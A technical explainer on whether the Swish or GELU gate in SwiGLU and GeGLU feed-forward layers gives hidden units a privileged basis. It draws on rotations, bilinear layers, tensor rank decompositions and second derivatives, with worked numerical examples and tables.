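# Does the Swish or GELU gate in SwiGLU and GeGLU layers give the hidden units a privileged basis?

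## What is a privileged basis, and what do SwiGLU and GeGLU layers compute?

A privileged basis is a set of coordinate axes that something about a neural network sets apart from the other axes that could describe the same numbers. SwiGLU and GeGLU are closely related designs for the feed-forward layer, a standard component of language models, and most current models use one or the other. Researchers trying to work out what a trained model computes want to know whether the hidden coordinates of these layers form a privileged basis, because the answer bears on whether it makes sense to study a single coordinate.

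A transformer language model keeps a vector, or list of numbers, for each token (a word or piece of a word) in its input. This vector, as the layers update it, is called the residual stream. Attention layers move information from one token to another, while feed-forward layers, or MLPs, work on each token's vector separately. Both kinds of layer add their results to the residual stream.

A traditional feed-forward layer multiplies its input x by a matrix to get a longer vector, applies a fixed activation function to each entry, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length. The activation function is often ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Each coordinate of the longer vector is called a hidden unit, or neuron. The model in Shazeer's *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020) has 768 coordinates in its stream and 3,072 hidden units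 in each traditional feed-forward layer.

### Axes, rotations and activation functions

A basis is a choice of axes. An arrow in the plane with coordinates (1, 0) along one pair of axes has coordinates (0.71, −0.71) along a pair turned by 45 degrees. Such a rotation changes the coordinates but preserves lengths and angles. In many dimensions, a rotation is a matrix R for which RᵀR is the identity, so Rᵀ undoes R.

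Suppose a layer had no activation function between its two matrices, so that it computed W₂W₁x. For any orthogonal matrix R, we could replace W₁ with RW₁ and W₂ with W₂Rᵀ. The hidden coordinates would change, but the output would stay the same, since W₂RᵀRW₁ = W₂W₁. It makes little sense to ask what hidden coordinate 17 stands for in such a layer, because an equally good description of the same layer has a different coordinate 17.

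An activation function ends this freedom, and two lines show why. Let R be the 45-degree turn and v = (0, −1).

ReLU(v) = (0, 0), so B·ReLU(v) = (0, 0) for every matrix B.

Rv = (0.71, −0.71), so ReLU(Rv) = (0.71, 0).

Rotating before the ReLU therefore has an effect that no later matrix B can reproduce or cancel. In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) worked out which invertible matrices, applied before each common activation function, can be reproduced by a matrix applied after it. For ReLU, these are only reorderings of the coordinates combined with positive rescalings. In a small image classifier, they also transformed the inputs of one ReLU layer, froze the network up to that point and retrained the rest. A random rotation reduced accuracy considerably more than a random reordering with rescaling did.

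### Where the term comes from

The term "privileged basis" entered interpretability research through a series of papers from the AI company Anthropic. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) wanted to reverse-engineer transformers, so they needed to know which vectors inside a model divide naturally into parts. Their paper, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, calls a basis privileged when some aspect of the architecture encourages features to line up with the axes. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a passage being in French. The paper lists the hidden units of feed-forward layers among the vectors with a privileged basis. It does not list the residual stream, because every layer reads from the stream and writes to it through matrices that could be adjusted to compensate for a rotation.

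A year later, *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) described the mechanism as symmetry breaking, in which an activation function makes some directions special and may thereby encourage features to align with them. The paper reserves "neuron" for the axes of a privileged basis and holds that it makes sense to ask whether an axis is interpretable only in such a basis.

If individual hidden units are meaningful, a researcher can study a layer by examining its few thousand units one at a time. Otherwise, the meaningful directions could be anywhere in a space of thousands of dimensions, and the researcher needs another method to find them. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. One proposed explanation is superposition, in which the network has more features to represent than it has neurons, so it stores them along overlapping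 directions.

### The gated layer

SwiGLU and GeGLU layers differ from the traditional design in having two matrices on the way in. With x as the input, both compute

f(x) = W_o(σ(W_g x) ⊙ W_u x).

The symbol ⊙ stands for multiplication entry by entry. W_g is the gate projection, whose output goes through the gate function σ. W_u is the value projection, whose output has no nonlinearity of its own, and the down projection W_o maps the hidden units back to the stream. Written out unit by unit, with g_i and u_i for row i of the gate and value projections and d_i for column i of the down projection, the same formula is

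f(x) = Σ_i σ(g_i·x) (u_i·x) d_i.

A hidden unit consists of a gate row g_i, a value row and a down column. The gate function's input, z = g_i·x, is called the gate pre-activation.

The two designs differ only in σ. SwiGLU uses Swish(z) = z·sigmoid(z) = z/(1 + e^(−z)), also called SiLU. GeGLU uses GELU(z) = z·Φ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Both functions are close to z when z is large and positive and close to zero when z is large and negative, with a shallow dip below zero in between.

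Leaving the gate function out altogether gives the bilinear layer,

f(x) = W_o(W_g x ⊙ W_u x),

in which every hidden unit is a product of two linear functions of the input. This is an old idea too. Shazeer traces gated linear units to Dauphin and colleagues in 2016, who used a plain sigmoid as the gate and also suggested dropping it, and they in turn credited the bilinear form to Mnih and Hinton. Bilinear layers perform almost as well as SwiGLU in language models, so the comparison is between two designs that work.

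PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen use SwiGLU, according to *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026). Google's Gemma and the later T5 models (T5-v1.1) use GeGLU. Both are GeGLU test cases in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026), a study of how to recover such a layer's weights from its outputs.

For example, a hidden unit in a SwiGLU layer might have gate row g = (−2, 2), value row u = (1, 1) and down column d = (0.5, −1). For the input x = (1, 2), its gate pre-activation is −2 + 4 = 2 and its value is 1 + 2 = 3. The gate function turns 2 into 2 × 0.881 = 1.76, so the unit's activation is 1.76 × 3 = 5.28, and the unit adds 5.28 × (0.5, −1) = (2.64, −5.28) to the layer's output. For the input −x, the pre-activation is −2 and the value is −3.

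| Gate function | Unit's activation at x | Unit's activation at −x |
|---|---|---|
| none (bilinear) | 6 | 6 |
| GELU | 5.86 | 0.14 |
| Swish | 5.28 | 0.72 |

A bilinear unit gives the same output for x and −x because both of its factors change sign. In SwiGLU and GeGLU units, the two outputs generally differ, and if the gate's input is large and positive at x, the output at −x is close to zero.

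The letters used for the weight matrices change from paper to paper. Shazeer uses V for the branch without the nonlinearity, but *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) uses it for the branch with the nonlinearity. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (Lyu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses V for the output matrix. The names in LLaMA-style code are more stable. They are gate, up and down, where "up" is the value projection, and *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) uses them too.

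| Source | Gate projection (W_g) | Value projection (W_u) | Down projection (W_o) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shazeer | W | V | W₂ |
| Pearce and colleagues | V | W | P |
| Lyu and colleagues | W | P | V |
| *Same Function, Different Gradients* | W_g | W_u | W_d |

Some of these works also write xW instead of Wx, which makes a hidden unit's gate weights a column of W rather than a row.

### Three things "privileged" can mean

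The 2021 definition combines a fact about architecture with an expectation about what training will do. Later authors have often kept only one of the two. For instance, *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has a lemma titled "the activation fixes the privileged basis", which concerns only which matrices commute with an activation function, not features. Researchers have used "privileged basis" for at least three separate claims.

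In the symmetry sense, a basis is privileged if rotating the hidden axes changes the layer. More exactly, the only rotations that can pass through the layer's inner operation for all weights are those that just reorder the axes or flip their signs. The ReLU layer above meets this definition, and so does a bilinear layer, because the entry-by-entry product doesn't commute with rotations either. For example, if a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1), their product a ⊙ b is (0, 0). Rotating both by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), whose product is (−0.5, 0.5), and no matrix can produce that from zero. *Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design* (2026) points out that in SwiGLU, rotations commute with neither the gate function nor the product. Relabelling the hidden units does leave a SwiGLU layer unchanged, as does multiplying a value row by a nonzero number and dividing the matching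 down column by the same number, but neither operation mixes different hidden units.

The uniqueness sense concerns the function that the layer computes. Here a basis is privileged if the function determines the hidden units, so that any other layer of the same kind and width with the same outputs must have the same units up to order and scale. A bilinear layer can fail this test. Consider one with two hidden units that both write to the same output number, where one unit computes x₁·x₁ and the other x₂·x₂. The output is x₁² + x₂². Now replace them with units that compute the squares of (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and (x₁ − x₂)/√2. The sum is again x₁² + x₂² for every input, although the new units look along diagonal directions. (In the language of tensors, the layer has more than one rank decomposition.)

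Rotations generally change a bilinear layer's output, but this one doesn't because the two down columns are equal. If they pointed in different directions, the same rotation would change the output. So this layer has a privileged basis in the symmetry sense, which concerns all possible weights, but not in the uniqueness sense, which concerns the particular function the layer computes.

The alignment sense is empirical and means that features in a trained network lie along the hidden units. Godfrey and colleagues tested something close to this in image models, using a method that scores how well a unit matches human concepts. In a standard ResNet-50, an image network with ReLUs, rotating the axes lowered the share of interpretable units. Rotation had no such effect in a modified ResNet-50 and a second network, both of which had no activation function where the units were measured. This is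 decent evidence that an activation function makes features align more closely with the axes, though it comes from vision models and from layers without gates.

Features can nevertheless align with the axes when the architecture is symmetric, or fail to align when it isn't. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, studied a 200-million-parameter language model in which a typical layer had extreme values on 20 to 60 of its 1,280 residual-stream coordinates. By the symmetry argument, those axes should be arbitrary. The architecture indeed had no preferred axes, since with a normalisation step that has none either, the team could rotate the whole trained model with almost no increase in loss. They tentatively attribute the outliers to Adam, the training algorithm, which scales the update of each weight separately and so depends on the axes in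 which the weights are stored. The outliers fall short of full alignment because they don't show that each coordinate has a meaning, but they do show that training can favour particular axes even when the architecture doesn't.

The opposite case is polysemantic neurons, where the activation function singles out the axes but the features don't align with them. How closely features follow the axes also depends on the layer's activation function. The Anthropic paper *Softmax Linear Units* reports that a change of architecture substantially raised the fraction of neurons that appear interpretable, with little or no loss in performance. By the symmetry criterion, both the original units and the new ones have a special basis, so one could not have predicted the difference from symmetry alone.

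### What is left for the gate to do

In the symmetry sense, the hidden axes of a SwiGLU or GeGLU layer are special with or without Swish or GELU, because the entry-by-entry product already rules out rotations. The usual argument attributes a privileged basis to the activation function. This works for a traditional feed-forward layer, where removing the activation function restores symmetry under every rotation. For SwiGLU and GeGLU, the activation function is the wrong explanation, or at least only part of it.

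The gate function can distinguish sets of hidden units that the product alone leaves interchangeable, which matters for the uniqueness sense of a privileged basis. With Swish gates, the original pair of units that computed x₁² + x₂² gives 1.46 at x = (1, 1), and the diagonal pair, which was interchangeable with it in the bilinear layer, gives 1.61. The two pairs differ by 10 percent there but by only 2 percent at x = (0.1, 0.1), so how clearly the gate distinguishes them depends on the size of its inputs.

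## How free is the choice of hidden units in a purely bilinear layer?

Without a gate function, two different pairs of hidden units can both compute x₁² + x₂². Some changes to a unit never affect the layer's output, but they don't mix one unit with another. Whether a bilinear layer's units can be exchanged for genuinely different ones depends on its weights, so the example doesn't show that all bilinear layers lack preferred hidden axes.

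### The tensor behind the layer

A bilinear layer computes Σ_i (g_i·x)(u_i·x) d_i. Multiplying out the two dot products gives, for output number k,

f_k(x) = Σ_{j,l} T_kjl x_j x_l, with T_kjl = Σ_i d_ik g_ij u_il.

T is a third-order tensor, meaning its entries have three indices. T_kjl is the weight on the product of input coordinates j and l in output k. More compactly, T = Σ_i d_i ⊗ g_i ⊗ u_i, where ⊗ is the outer product, the array of all products of one entry from each vector.

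Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, put bilinear layers in this form and showed that when the input is a combination of several features, the layer's response is a sum of terms that each involve only two of them. A researcher can therefore study the interactions pair by pair. Sharkey's tensor leaves out the down projection, so one of its indices still numbers the hidden units. Pearce and colleagues usually multiply the down projection in, which sums over the hidden units and leaves a tensor with only an output index and two input indices.

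The function depends on even less than T. Since x_j x_l equals x_l x_j, only the sum of T_kjl and T_klj matters. Take the unit with gate row (−2, 2) and value row (1, 1). Its product is (−2x₁ + 2x₂)(x₁ + x₂), in which the cross terms −2x₁x₂ and 2x₁x₂ cancel, leaving −2x₁² + 2x₂². In general, any matrix is the sum of a symmetric part and an antisymmetric part, and the antisymmetric part contributes zero when the same x stands on both sides. Writing sym(g ⊗ u) for ½(g ⊗ u + u ⊗ g), the layer's function depends only on

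S = Σ_i d_i ⊗ sym(g_i ⊗ u_i).

The function also determines S completely. For a symmetric matrix M and any vectors a and b,

aᵀMb = ½[(a + b)ᵀM(a + b) − aᵀMa − bᵀMb],

so the outputs at a, b and a + b are enough to recover aᵀMb, and suitable choices of a and b recover every entry. Mathematicians call this polarisation. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, use it to compare models by their weights. The basic form of their similarity score equals 1 exactly when two models compute the same function up to a positive factor, however different their hidden units are.

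Two bilinear layers therefore compute the same function exactly when they have the same S. Choosing different hidden units for the same function means writing S as a different sum of such terms, that is, choosing another rank decomposition.

### Why the hidden vector can't simply be rotated

Three changes always leave the layer's output the same. We can reorder the units, swap a unit's gate row with its value row, or multiply g_i by α and u_i by β and divide d_i by αβ. *Gated MLPs as Symmetry-Broken Rank-1 Bilinear Attention* (Breslow, 2026) discusses the swap and the rescaling of one row against the other, both of which a Swish or GELU gate generally rules out. Swapping and rescaling are the only changes possible within a single unit, because the polynomial (g·x)(u·x) factors into linear pieces in only one way, up to order and scale.

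Rotations are not on this list. As the earlier 45-degree example showed, (Qa) ⊙ (Qb) generally differs from Q(a ⊙ b), where a = W_g x, b = W_u x and Q is the rotation. The reason is that hidden unit k, after the rotation, computes

(Σ_i Q_ki a_i)(Σ_j Q_kj b_j),

which contains cross terms such as a₁b₂. The original hidden vector a ⊙ b contains only a₁b₁, a₂b₂ and so on, so no down projection can turn one into the other for all a and b unless the cross terms vanish. For that, each row of Q must have a single nonzero entry, and a rotation of this kind only reorders axes and flips signs.

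Neither Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024) nor Sharkey shows that one can rotate the hidden units after the product has tied W_g and W_u together, though both can easily give that impression. *Weight-based Decomposition*, the 2024 paper, argues that element-wise nonlinearities make neurons a privileged basis, which makes linear combinations of neurons hard to work with, and it offers bilinear layers as an alternative. The paper is right about linear combinations, since a weighted sum of bilinear units is again a quadratic function described by one matrix, while a weighted sum of ReLU units has no comparable simplification. Sharkey calls the choice of feature directions somewhat arbitrary because linear transformations "do not imply any particular privileged basis", but that remark concerns directions in the outputs of W_g and W_u, each taken as a linear map by itself.

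### Units that share a down column

Rotation does work when two units have the same down column d. Their joint contribution is then (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂)d. The sum in brackets is the dot product of the vectors a = (a₁, a₂) and b = (b₁, b₂), which stays the same when both vectors are rotated by the same angle.

In the x₁² + x₂² example, turning the two units by any angle θ gives

(x₁cos θ + x₂sin θ)² + (−x₁sin θ + x₂cos θ)² = x₁² + x₂².

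When the squares are expanded, the cross terms 2x₁x₂ sin θ cos θ have opposite signs and cancel, and the coefficients of x₁² and x₂² are each cos²θ + sin²θ = 1. The diagonal pair is therefore only one of infinitely many pairs that give the same function, and nothing about the function favours any of them.

There are alternatives besides rotations. The units x₁(x₁ + cx₂) and x₂(x₂ − cx₁) add up to x₁² + x₂² for every number c. The gate rows stay on the original axes, while the value rows become (1, c) and (−c, 1). This change adds an antisymmetric part to T, which does not affect the output.

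The reason is that S is effectively a matrix when all the units share a down column. *A concise proof of Kruskal's theorem on tensor decomposition* (2009) points out that a matrix of rank two or more can always be written as a sum of rank-one matrices in more than one way, whereas a third-order tensor can have a unique decomposition into rank-one tensors.

### Eigenvectors in place of hidden units

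Pearce and colleagues put the freedom of matrices to use for a whole layer. They pick one output direction w, such as the direction that raises an image classifier's score for the digit 5, and consider only w·f(x). Each down column then counts only through the number w·d_i, so all the units in effect write to the same place. The layer reduces to one symmetric matrix, which they call an interaction matrix:

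M_w = Σ_i (w·d_i) sym(g_i ⊗ u_i).

A symmetric matrix has a set of perpendicular eigenvectors v_j, directions that it only stretches, each by a factor λ_j called its eigenvalue. In terms of these,

w·f(x) = xᵀM_w x = Σ_j λ_j (v_j·x)².

Each term behaves like a hidden unit whose gate row and value row are both v_j. The full description is exact, and dropping the terms with small eigenvalues gives a shorter, approximate one.

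In classifiers of handwritten digits, the leading eigenvectors often look like pen strokes or whole digits. For the digit 5, two of them respond to the horizontal top stroke at different positions. The top eigenvectors from separate training runs had cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9, where 1 means the same direction. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg found that keeping only ten eigenvectors per digit in a model with 300 dimensions reduced accuracy by less than 1 percent.

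In language models, the team took its output directions from sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to break activations into features. One feature was active on negations such as "not" and raised the probability of positive words. Its interaction matrix had two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66. A word with negative sentiment activates both eigenvectors about equally, so their contributions cancel, but adding a negation strongly activates the eigenvector with the positive eigenvalue. Across three bilinear language models, a single eigenvector predicted a feature's activation with an average correlation of about 0.65 on inputs where the feature was active. These correlations depend heavily on how long the autoencoder has trained. In one series, training sixteen times longer raised the average correlation for two eigenvectors from 0.17 to 0.59, though the autoencoder's reconstruction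 error barely changed. How well a few eigenvectors predict a feature therefore depends partly on the chosen output directions as well as on the layer.

Each output direction has its own set of eigenvectors, so the eigenvectors don't form a new hidden basis for the layer. The smallest of the three language models has 512 stream coordinates and 2,048 hidden units per layer. Fully describing one of its layers this way takes 512 output directions with up to 512 eigenvectors each, or up to 262,144 squared terms. These terms compute the same function as the layer, but they don't form another layer of the same width, so the method doesn't show that the original units were arbitrary.

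The researcher also chooses to require that the directions be perpendicular. This requirement normally picks out one of the many ways to write M_w as a sum of squares, but it fails to do so for x₁² + x₂², where both eigenvalues are 1 and any perpendicular pair works. Pearce and colleagues expect the requirement to make eigenvectors harder to interpret when many eigenvalues are large, and they do not guarantee that an eigenvector stands for only one thing.

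### When the function fixes the units without a gate

The freedom shrinks when a decomposition has to work for all output directions at once, and it can disappear. The classic result is a theorem that Joseph Kruskal proved in 1977. It uses the k-rank of a list of vectors, which is the largest number k such that every choice of k vectors from the list is linearly independent. Three vectors in a plane have k-rank 2 if no two are parallel, and k-rank 1 if two of them are. For a tensor T = Σ_i d_i ⊗ g_i ⊗ u_i with m terms, where k_d, k_g and k_u are the k-ranks of the three lists, the terms are unique up to order if

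k_d + k_g + k_u ≥ 2m + 2.

In words, if the down columns, gate rows and value rows are each varied enough, no other set of m or fewer terms adds up to the same tensor. The x₁² + x₂² layer fails this condition because its down columns are equal, so its k-ranks are 1, 2 and 2, which add up to 5 instead of the required 6. Lovitz and Petrov (2021), in *A generalization of Kruskal's theorem on tensor decomposition*, cite a proof that the inequality cannot be relaxed even by one. But the condition is sufficient, not necessary, and their generalisation proves uniqueness for some tensors that fail it.

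Applying the theorem to a bilinear layer has a pitfall. Consider a layer that keeps the two squares apart, with x₁² as its first output and x₂² as its second. All three k-ranks are now 2, so Kruskal's condition holds. But

x₁² = (x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂) + x₂².

We can therefore build the same function from two different units, one that computes (x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂) and writes to the first output, and one that computes x₂² and writes to both. The width is unchanged. This is consistent with Kruskal's theorem, which is about T, because the two layers have different Ts. The function determines only S, which is the same for both layers.

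If every unit had to be a square, the original pair would be unique. *Identifiability of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks* (Usevich, Borsoi and colleagues, 2025) studies networks whose units are powers of a single linear function. Two squared units are unique if their two rows are linearly independent and their two down columns are too. This result doesn't cover the alternative above because one of its units has different gate and value rows. With a single output, the paper's general condition never holds for squares, which is consistent with the x₁² + x₂² example.

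Applying Kruskal's theorem directly to S doesn't help either. A unit whose gate and value rows point in different directions becomes two terms, ½ d ⊗ g ⊗ u and ½ d ⊗ u ⊗ g, with the same down column. The repeated column makes k_d equal to 1. With N terms, the other two k-ranks are at most N, so the sum is at most 2N + 1, which is below the required 2N + 2.

The suitable theorems treat each unit as one block, a vector times a matrix of rank at most two. Domanov and De Lathauwer (2018), in *On uniqueness and computation of the decomposition of a tensor*, collect several. In the terms of a bilinear layer, one of them guarantees unique units, up to reordering, swapping and rescaling, if all the gate and value rows together are linearly independent and no two down columns are parallel. Another is a version of Kruskal's condition. Let k′ be the largest number such that any k′ units have linearly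 independent gate and value rows, all taken together. Then the units are unique if the down columns are linearly independent and

k_d + 2k′ ≥ 2m + 2.

With 512 inputs and outputs, the condition on all the rows can hold for at most 256 hidden units, and the Kruskal-type condition for at most 510. The language model above has 2,048 hidden units, so neither theorem applies to it.

Counting parameters suggests that such a layer still has little freedom. Yang (2013) shows in *On partial and generic uniqueness of block term tensor decompositions* that a tensor of this general kind has infinitely many decompositions if the terms have more free parameters than the tensor has entries. A layer of 2,048 units with 3 × 512 weights each has about 3.1 million free parameters, after subtracting two per unit for rescaling. The symmetrised tensor S has about 67 million independent entries, or 21 times as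 many. So the count gives no reason to expect a continuous family of alternatives, but it doesn't prove that the decomposition is unique.

Trained weights may also happen to leave some freedom, for example if columns of the down projection are parallel or if several units have parallel gate and value rows. Otherwise, the function that a bilinear layer of this size computes probably fixes its hidden units even without a Swish or GELU gate.

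## Which of these freedoms does the Swish or GELU gate remove?

Swish and GELU each consist of a straight line plus an even function, meaning one that takes the same value at z and −z. The sigmoid equals ½(1 + tanh(z/2)). The normal distribution function Φ(z) equals ½(1 + erf(z/√2)), where erf is the error function, an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1 as tanh does. Multiplying each by z gives

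Swish(z) = z/2 + (z/2)tanh(z/2),

GELU(z) = z/2 + (z/2)erf(z/√2).

Write h(z) for z·tanh(z/2) in the first case and z·erf(z/√2) in the second. The whole layer then splits exactly into two sums:

f(x) = ½ Σ_i (g_i·x)(u_i·x) d_i + ½ Σ_i h(g_i·x)(u_i·x) d_i.

The first sum, the bilinear part, is half the output of the bilinear layer with the same weights. The second, the non-bilinear part, contains everything the gate's curvature adds. A ReLU gate splits the same way, with h(z) = |z|. For large inputs, h for both Swish and GELU approaches |z|.

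### Separating the two parts

Replacing x by −x leaves the bilinear part unchanged, as in any bilinear layer. The non-bilinear part changes sign, because the value changes sign and h stays the same. The average of f(x) and f(−x) is therefore the bilinear part, and half their difference is the non-bilinear part.

In the earlier single-unit example, the Swish activations are 5.28 at x and 0.72 at −x. Their average is 3, half of the bilinear unit's 6, and half their difference is 2.28. The GELU activations also average 3. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* uses this split into average and half-difference as one step in recovering a layer's weights. The split works only if the layer has no biases, because with a bias, reversing x no longer reverses the pre-activation. Shazeer left biases out of the transformer versions of these layers.

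If two gated layers compute the same function, they agree at both x and −x, so their bilinear parts agree and so do their non-bilinear parts. Any change of hidden units that preserves a gated layer's function must therefore also preserve the function of the bilinear layer with the same weights. The non-bilinear part can rule out some of these changes, so the gated layer may have less freedom than the bilinear layer but never more. If the bilinear function determines the hidden units, the gated function does too.

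A unit's non-bilinear part almost vanishes when its gate input is tiny. *nGPT* (2024) describes a transformer that keeps its vectors at length 1, so each gate input, before rescaling, is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. For random vectors in d dimensions, this cosine is typically about 0.8/√d in size, or 0.025 when d is 1,024. At that size, Swish(z) is close to z/2, and a unit's non-bilinear part is only about 1 percent of its bilinear part. The transformer multiplies the gate inputs by √d to get the benefit of the nonlinearity.

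### The two-unit example with a gate

Without a gate function, any rotation of the pair of units that computed x₁² + x₂² left the output unchanged. In the original pair, the first unit has (1, 0) as both its gate row and its value row, and the second has (0, 1). With a Swish gate and the input x = (a, 0), the second unit contributes nothing, and the output is

a·Swish(a) = (a²/2)(1 + tanh(a/2)).

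Rotating the pair by 45 degrees gives units with rows (1, 1)/√2 and (−1, 1)/√2. Their gate pre-activations at the same input are a/√2 and −a/√2. Each unit contributes a²/4 to the bilinear part. The units' tanh terms have equal size and opposite signs, so they cancel, and the output is a²/2. The same cancellation happens with GELU.

| a | Either pair, no gate function | Original pair, Swish | Original pair, GELU | Rotated pair, Swish or GELU |
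|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.00525 | 0.00540 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.731 | 0.841 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 16 | 15.7 | 16.0 | 8 |

With Swish, the original pair's output is larger than the rotated pair's by 5 percent at a = 0.1, 46 percent at a = 1, and 96 percent at a = 4. The ratio approaches 2 as a grows.

The gap also depends on the direction of the input. At x = (0, 1), both rotated units have positive pre-activations, and with Swish the original pair gives 0.731 and the rotated pair gives 0.670. The signs of the rows matter too. If the second rotated unit has rows (1, −1)/√2 instead of (−1, 1)/√2, the rotated pair gives 0.670 at x = (1, 0) rather than 0.5. Without a gate function, this reversal would have no effect.

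No other angle restores the original function. For small inputs, tanh(z/2) is approximately z/2, so the original pair's non-bilinear part is approximately ¼(x₁³ + x₂³). A turn by θ changes the coefficient of x₁³ to ¼(cos³θ − sin³θ) and that of x₂³ to ¼(cos³θ + sin³θ). Both equal ¼ only if sin θ = 0 and cos θ = 1, which means no turn. For GELU, the factor ¼ becomes about 0.40, and the argument is the same.

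The bilinear layer had other alternatives besides rotations. One kept the gate rows on the axes and changed the value rows to (1, c) and (−c, 1). With a Swish gate, this changes the output by

c·x₁x₂(sigmoid(x₁) − sigmoid(x₂)).

At x = (2, 1) with c = 1, the output rises from 4.25 to 4.55. The change is zero whenever x₁ = x₂ or either coordinate is zero, so a test at (a, 0) would have missed it.

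Another alternative was for a layer whose two outputs are x₁² and x₂². It replaced the unit for x₁² with one that computed (x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂), and let the unit for x₂² write to both outputs. With a Swish gate on the first factor of each unit, the first output at x = (1, −1) is 0.73 with the original units and 0.27 with the alternative ones.

Some special weights still allow mixing. For instance, if two units have the same gate row, the gate multiplies both values by the same number, so one can redistribute the value rows and down columns between the two units.

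### Which changes survive

The table lists the changes that leave a bilinear layer's output the same and shows how each affects the output when the layer has a Swish or GELU gate. "Changed" means the output changes for typical weights.

| Change to the hidden units | No gate function | ReLU gate | Swish or GELU gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder whole units | same | same | same |
| Multiply a value row by a nonzero number and divide its down column by it | same | same | same |
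| Multiply a gate row by a positive number and divide its value row by it | same | same | changed |
| Reverse the signs of a unit's gate row and value row | same | changed | changed |
| Swap a unit's gate row with its value row | same | changed | changed |
| Rotate two units that share a down column | same | changed | changed |

**Reordering** is still possible because the output is a sum over units, whose order doesn't matter. The gate row, value row and down column of each unit must move together. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) proves this in matrix form and notes that, because unit numbers are arbitrary, anyone comparing lists of important units from methods such as "knowledge neurons" must first settle on an ordering.

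The value/down rescaling survives because the output is linear in the value when the gate is fixed, as *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) points out. *Neural Compression over Equivalence Classes* (2026) uses such freedoms to search among equivalent sets of weights for one that compresses into fewer bytes. An ungated GELU layer has less freedom because it allows only reordering the hidden units, according to *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025).

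**Rescaling the gate row against the value row** by a factor α would require

z·sigmoid(αz) = z·sigmoid(z)

for every z. The sigmoid is strictly increasing, so this holds only for α = 1. GELU has Φ in place of the sigmoid and fails for the same reason. If the unit with pre-activation 2 and value 3 gets a gate row ten times as long and a value row a tenth as long, its activation rises from 5.28 to 6.00. The opposite change lowers it to 3.30. A longer gate row makes Swish act more like ReLU, and a shorter one makes it act more like z/2, so the length of a gate row affects what the unit computes and isn't just a convention. ReLU itself satisfies ReLU(αz) = α·ReLU(z) for positive α, so a ReLU gate keeps this freedom.

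**Reversing both signs** replaces sigmoid(z) with sigmoid(−z) = 1 − sigmoid(z) and leaves the product of pre-activation and value unchanged. Replacing x by −x has the same effect on the unit. With ReLU, the reversal turns off a unit that was on.

**Swapping** the two rows preserves the activation only if σ(a)b = σ(b)a for all a and b. Breslow divides by ab to get σ(a)/a = σ(b)/b, so σ(z)/z must be constant and σ must be linear. The ratio is not constant for Swish, where it is sigmoid(z), for GELU, where it is Φ(z), or for ReLU, where it jumps from 0 to 1. In the example unit, swapping the rows makes the pre-activation 3 and the value 2, which changes the activation from 5.28 to 5.72.

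Breslow reaches this conclusion by comparing a gated layer to attention, where the gate row acts as a query and the value row as a key. In that comparison, a layer that applied its nonlinearity after the product, as σ((g·x)(u·x)), would keep both the swap and the rescaling. The two rows therefore have different roles because the nonlinearity acts on only one of them. Breslow offers the comparison as an interpretation and reports no experiments, but the symmetry proofs don't depend on it.

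Rescaling, sign reversal and swapping each act within a single hidden unit. Losing these freedoms fixes which row is the gate, how long it is and which way it points, but none of them could have mixed one unit with another. Only the last row of the table and the other re-decompositions affect the choice of hidden axes. A bilinear layer of realistic size probably has little of that freedom to begin with, so the Swish or GELU gate may remove less there than the two-unit example suggests.

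### What the second derivatives show

The two-unit example is tiny, but second derivatives explain how the gate distinguishes units in a layer of any width. Differentiating one unit's activation σ(g·x)(u·x) with respect to x gives

σ′(z)(u·x) g + σ(z) u, with z = g·x.

Differentiating again, and adding up the units with their weights d_ik in output k, gives the matrix of second derivatives

H_k(x) = Σ_i d_ik [σ″(z_i)(u_i·x) g_i g_iᵀ + σ′(z_i)(g_i u_iᵀ + u_i g_iᵀ)].

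In a bilinear layer, σ′ is 1 and σ″ is 0, so H_k is the same matrix at every input. Different sets of units can add up to that matrix. With Swish or GELU, each unit's coefficients depend on its own pre-activation and so vary with x. A different set of units would therefore have to match H_k at every input.

In the example, every H for the original Swish pair is diagonal, since each unit involves only its own axis. At x = 0 both pairs have the identity matrix as their H, so second derivatives at that one point cannot tell them apart. At x = (1, 0) they can:

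- original pair: rows (2.16, 0) and (0, 1)
- rotated pair: rows (1, 0.93) and (0.93, 1)

The rotated pair's matrix has its eigenvectors along the diagonals, where that pair's gate rows point.

In the formula, the matrix g_i g_iᵀ appears in its own term, multiplied by σ″, whereas u_i appears only in combination with g_i. There is no u_i u_iᵀ term because the value is linear in x, so its second derivative is zero. The gate's curvature therefore singles out the directions of the gate rows. *Cryptanalytic Extraction* notes that the u_i u_iᵀ term is missing and uses the isolated g_i g_iᵀ to search for gate rows.

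For Swish, σ″ is 0.5 at z = 0, reaches zero at about z = ±2.4 and stays small beyond that. For GELU, it is 0.80 at z = 0 and reaches zero at ±1.41. Near an input whose pre-activations are all far from zero, each unit is therefore nearly bilinear or nearly switched off, so small changes to the input give little information about the gate rows. This is compatible with the large gap at a = 4 in the two-unit example, where the rotated pair has one gate on and one off, so the comparison covers both sides of the gate's transition.

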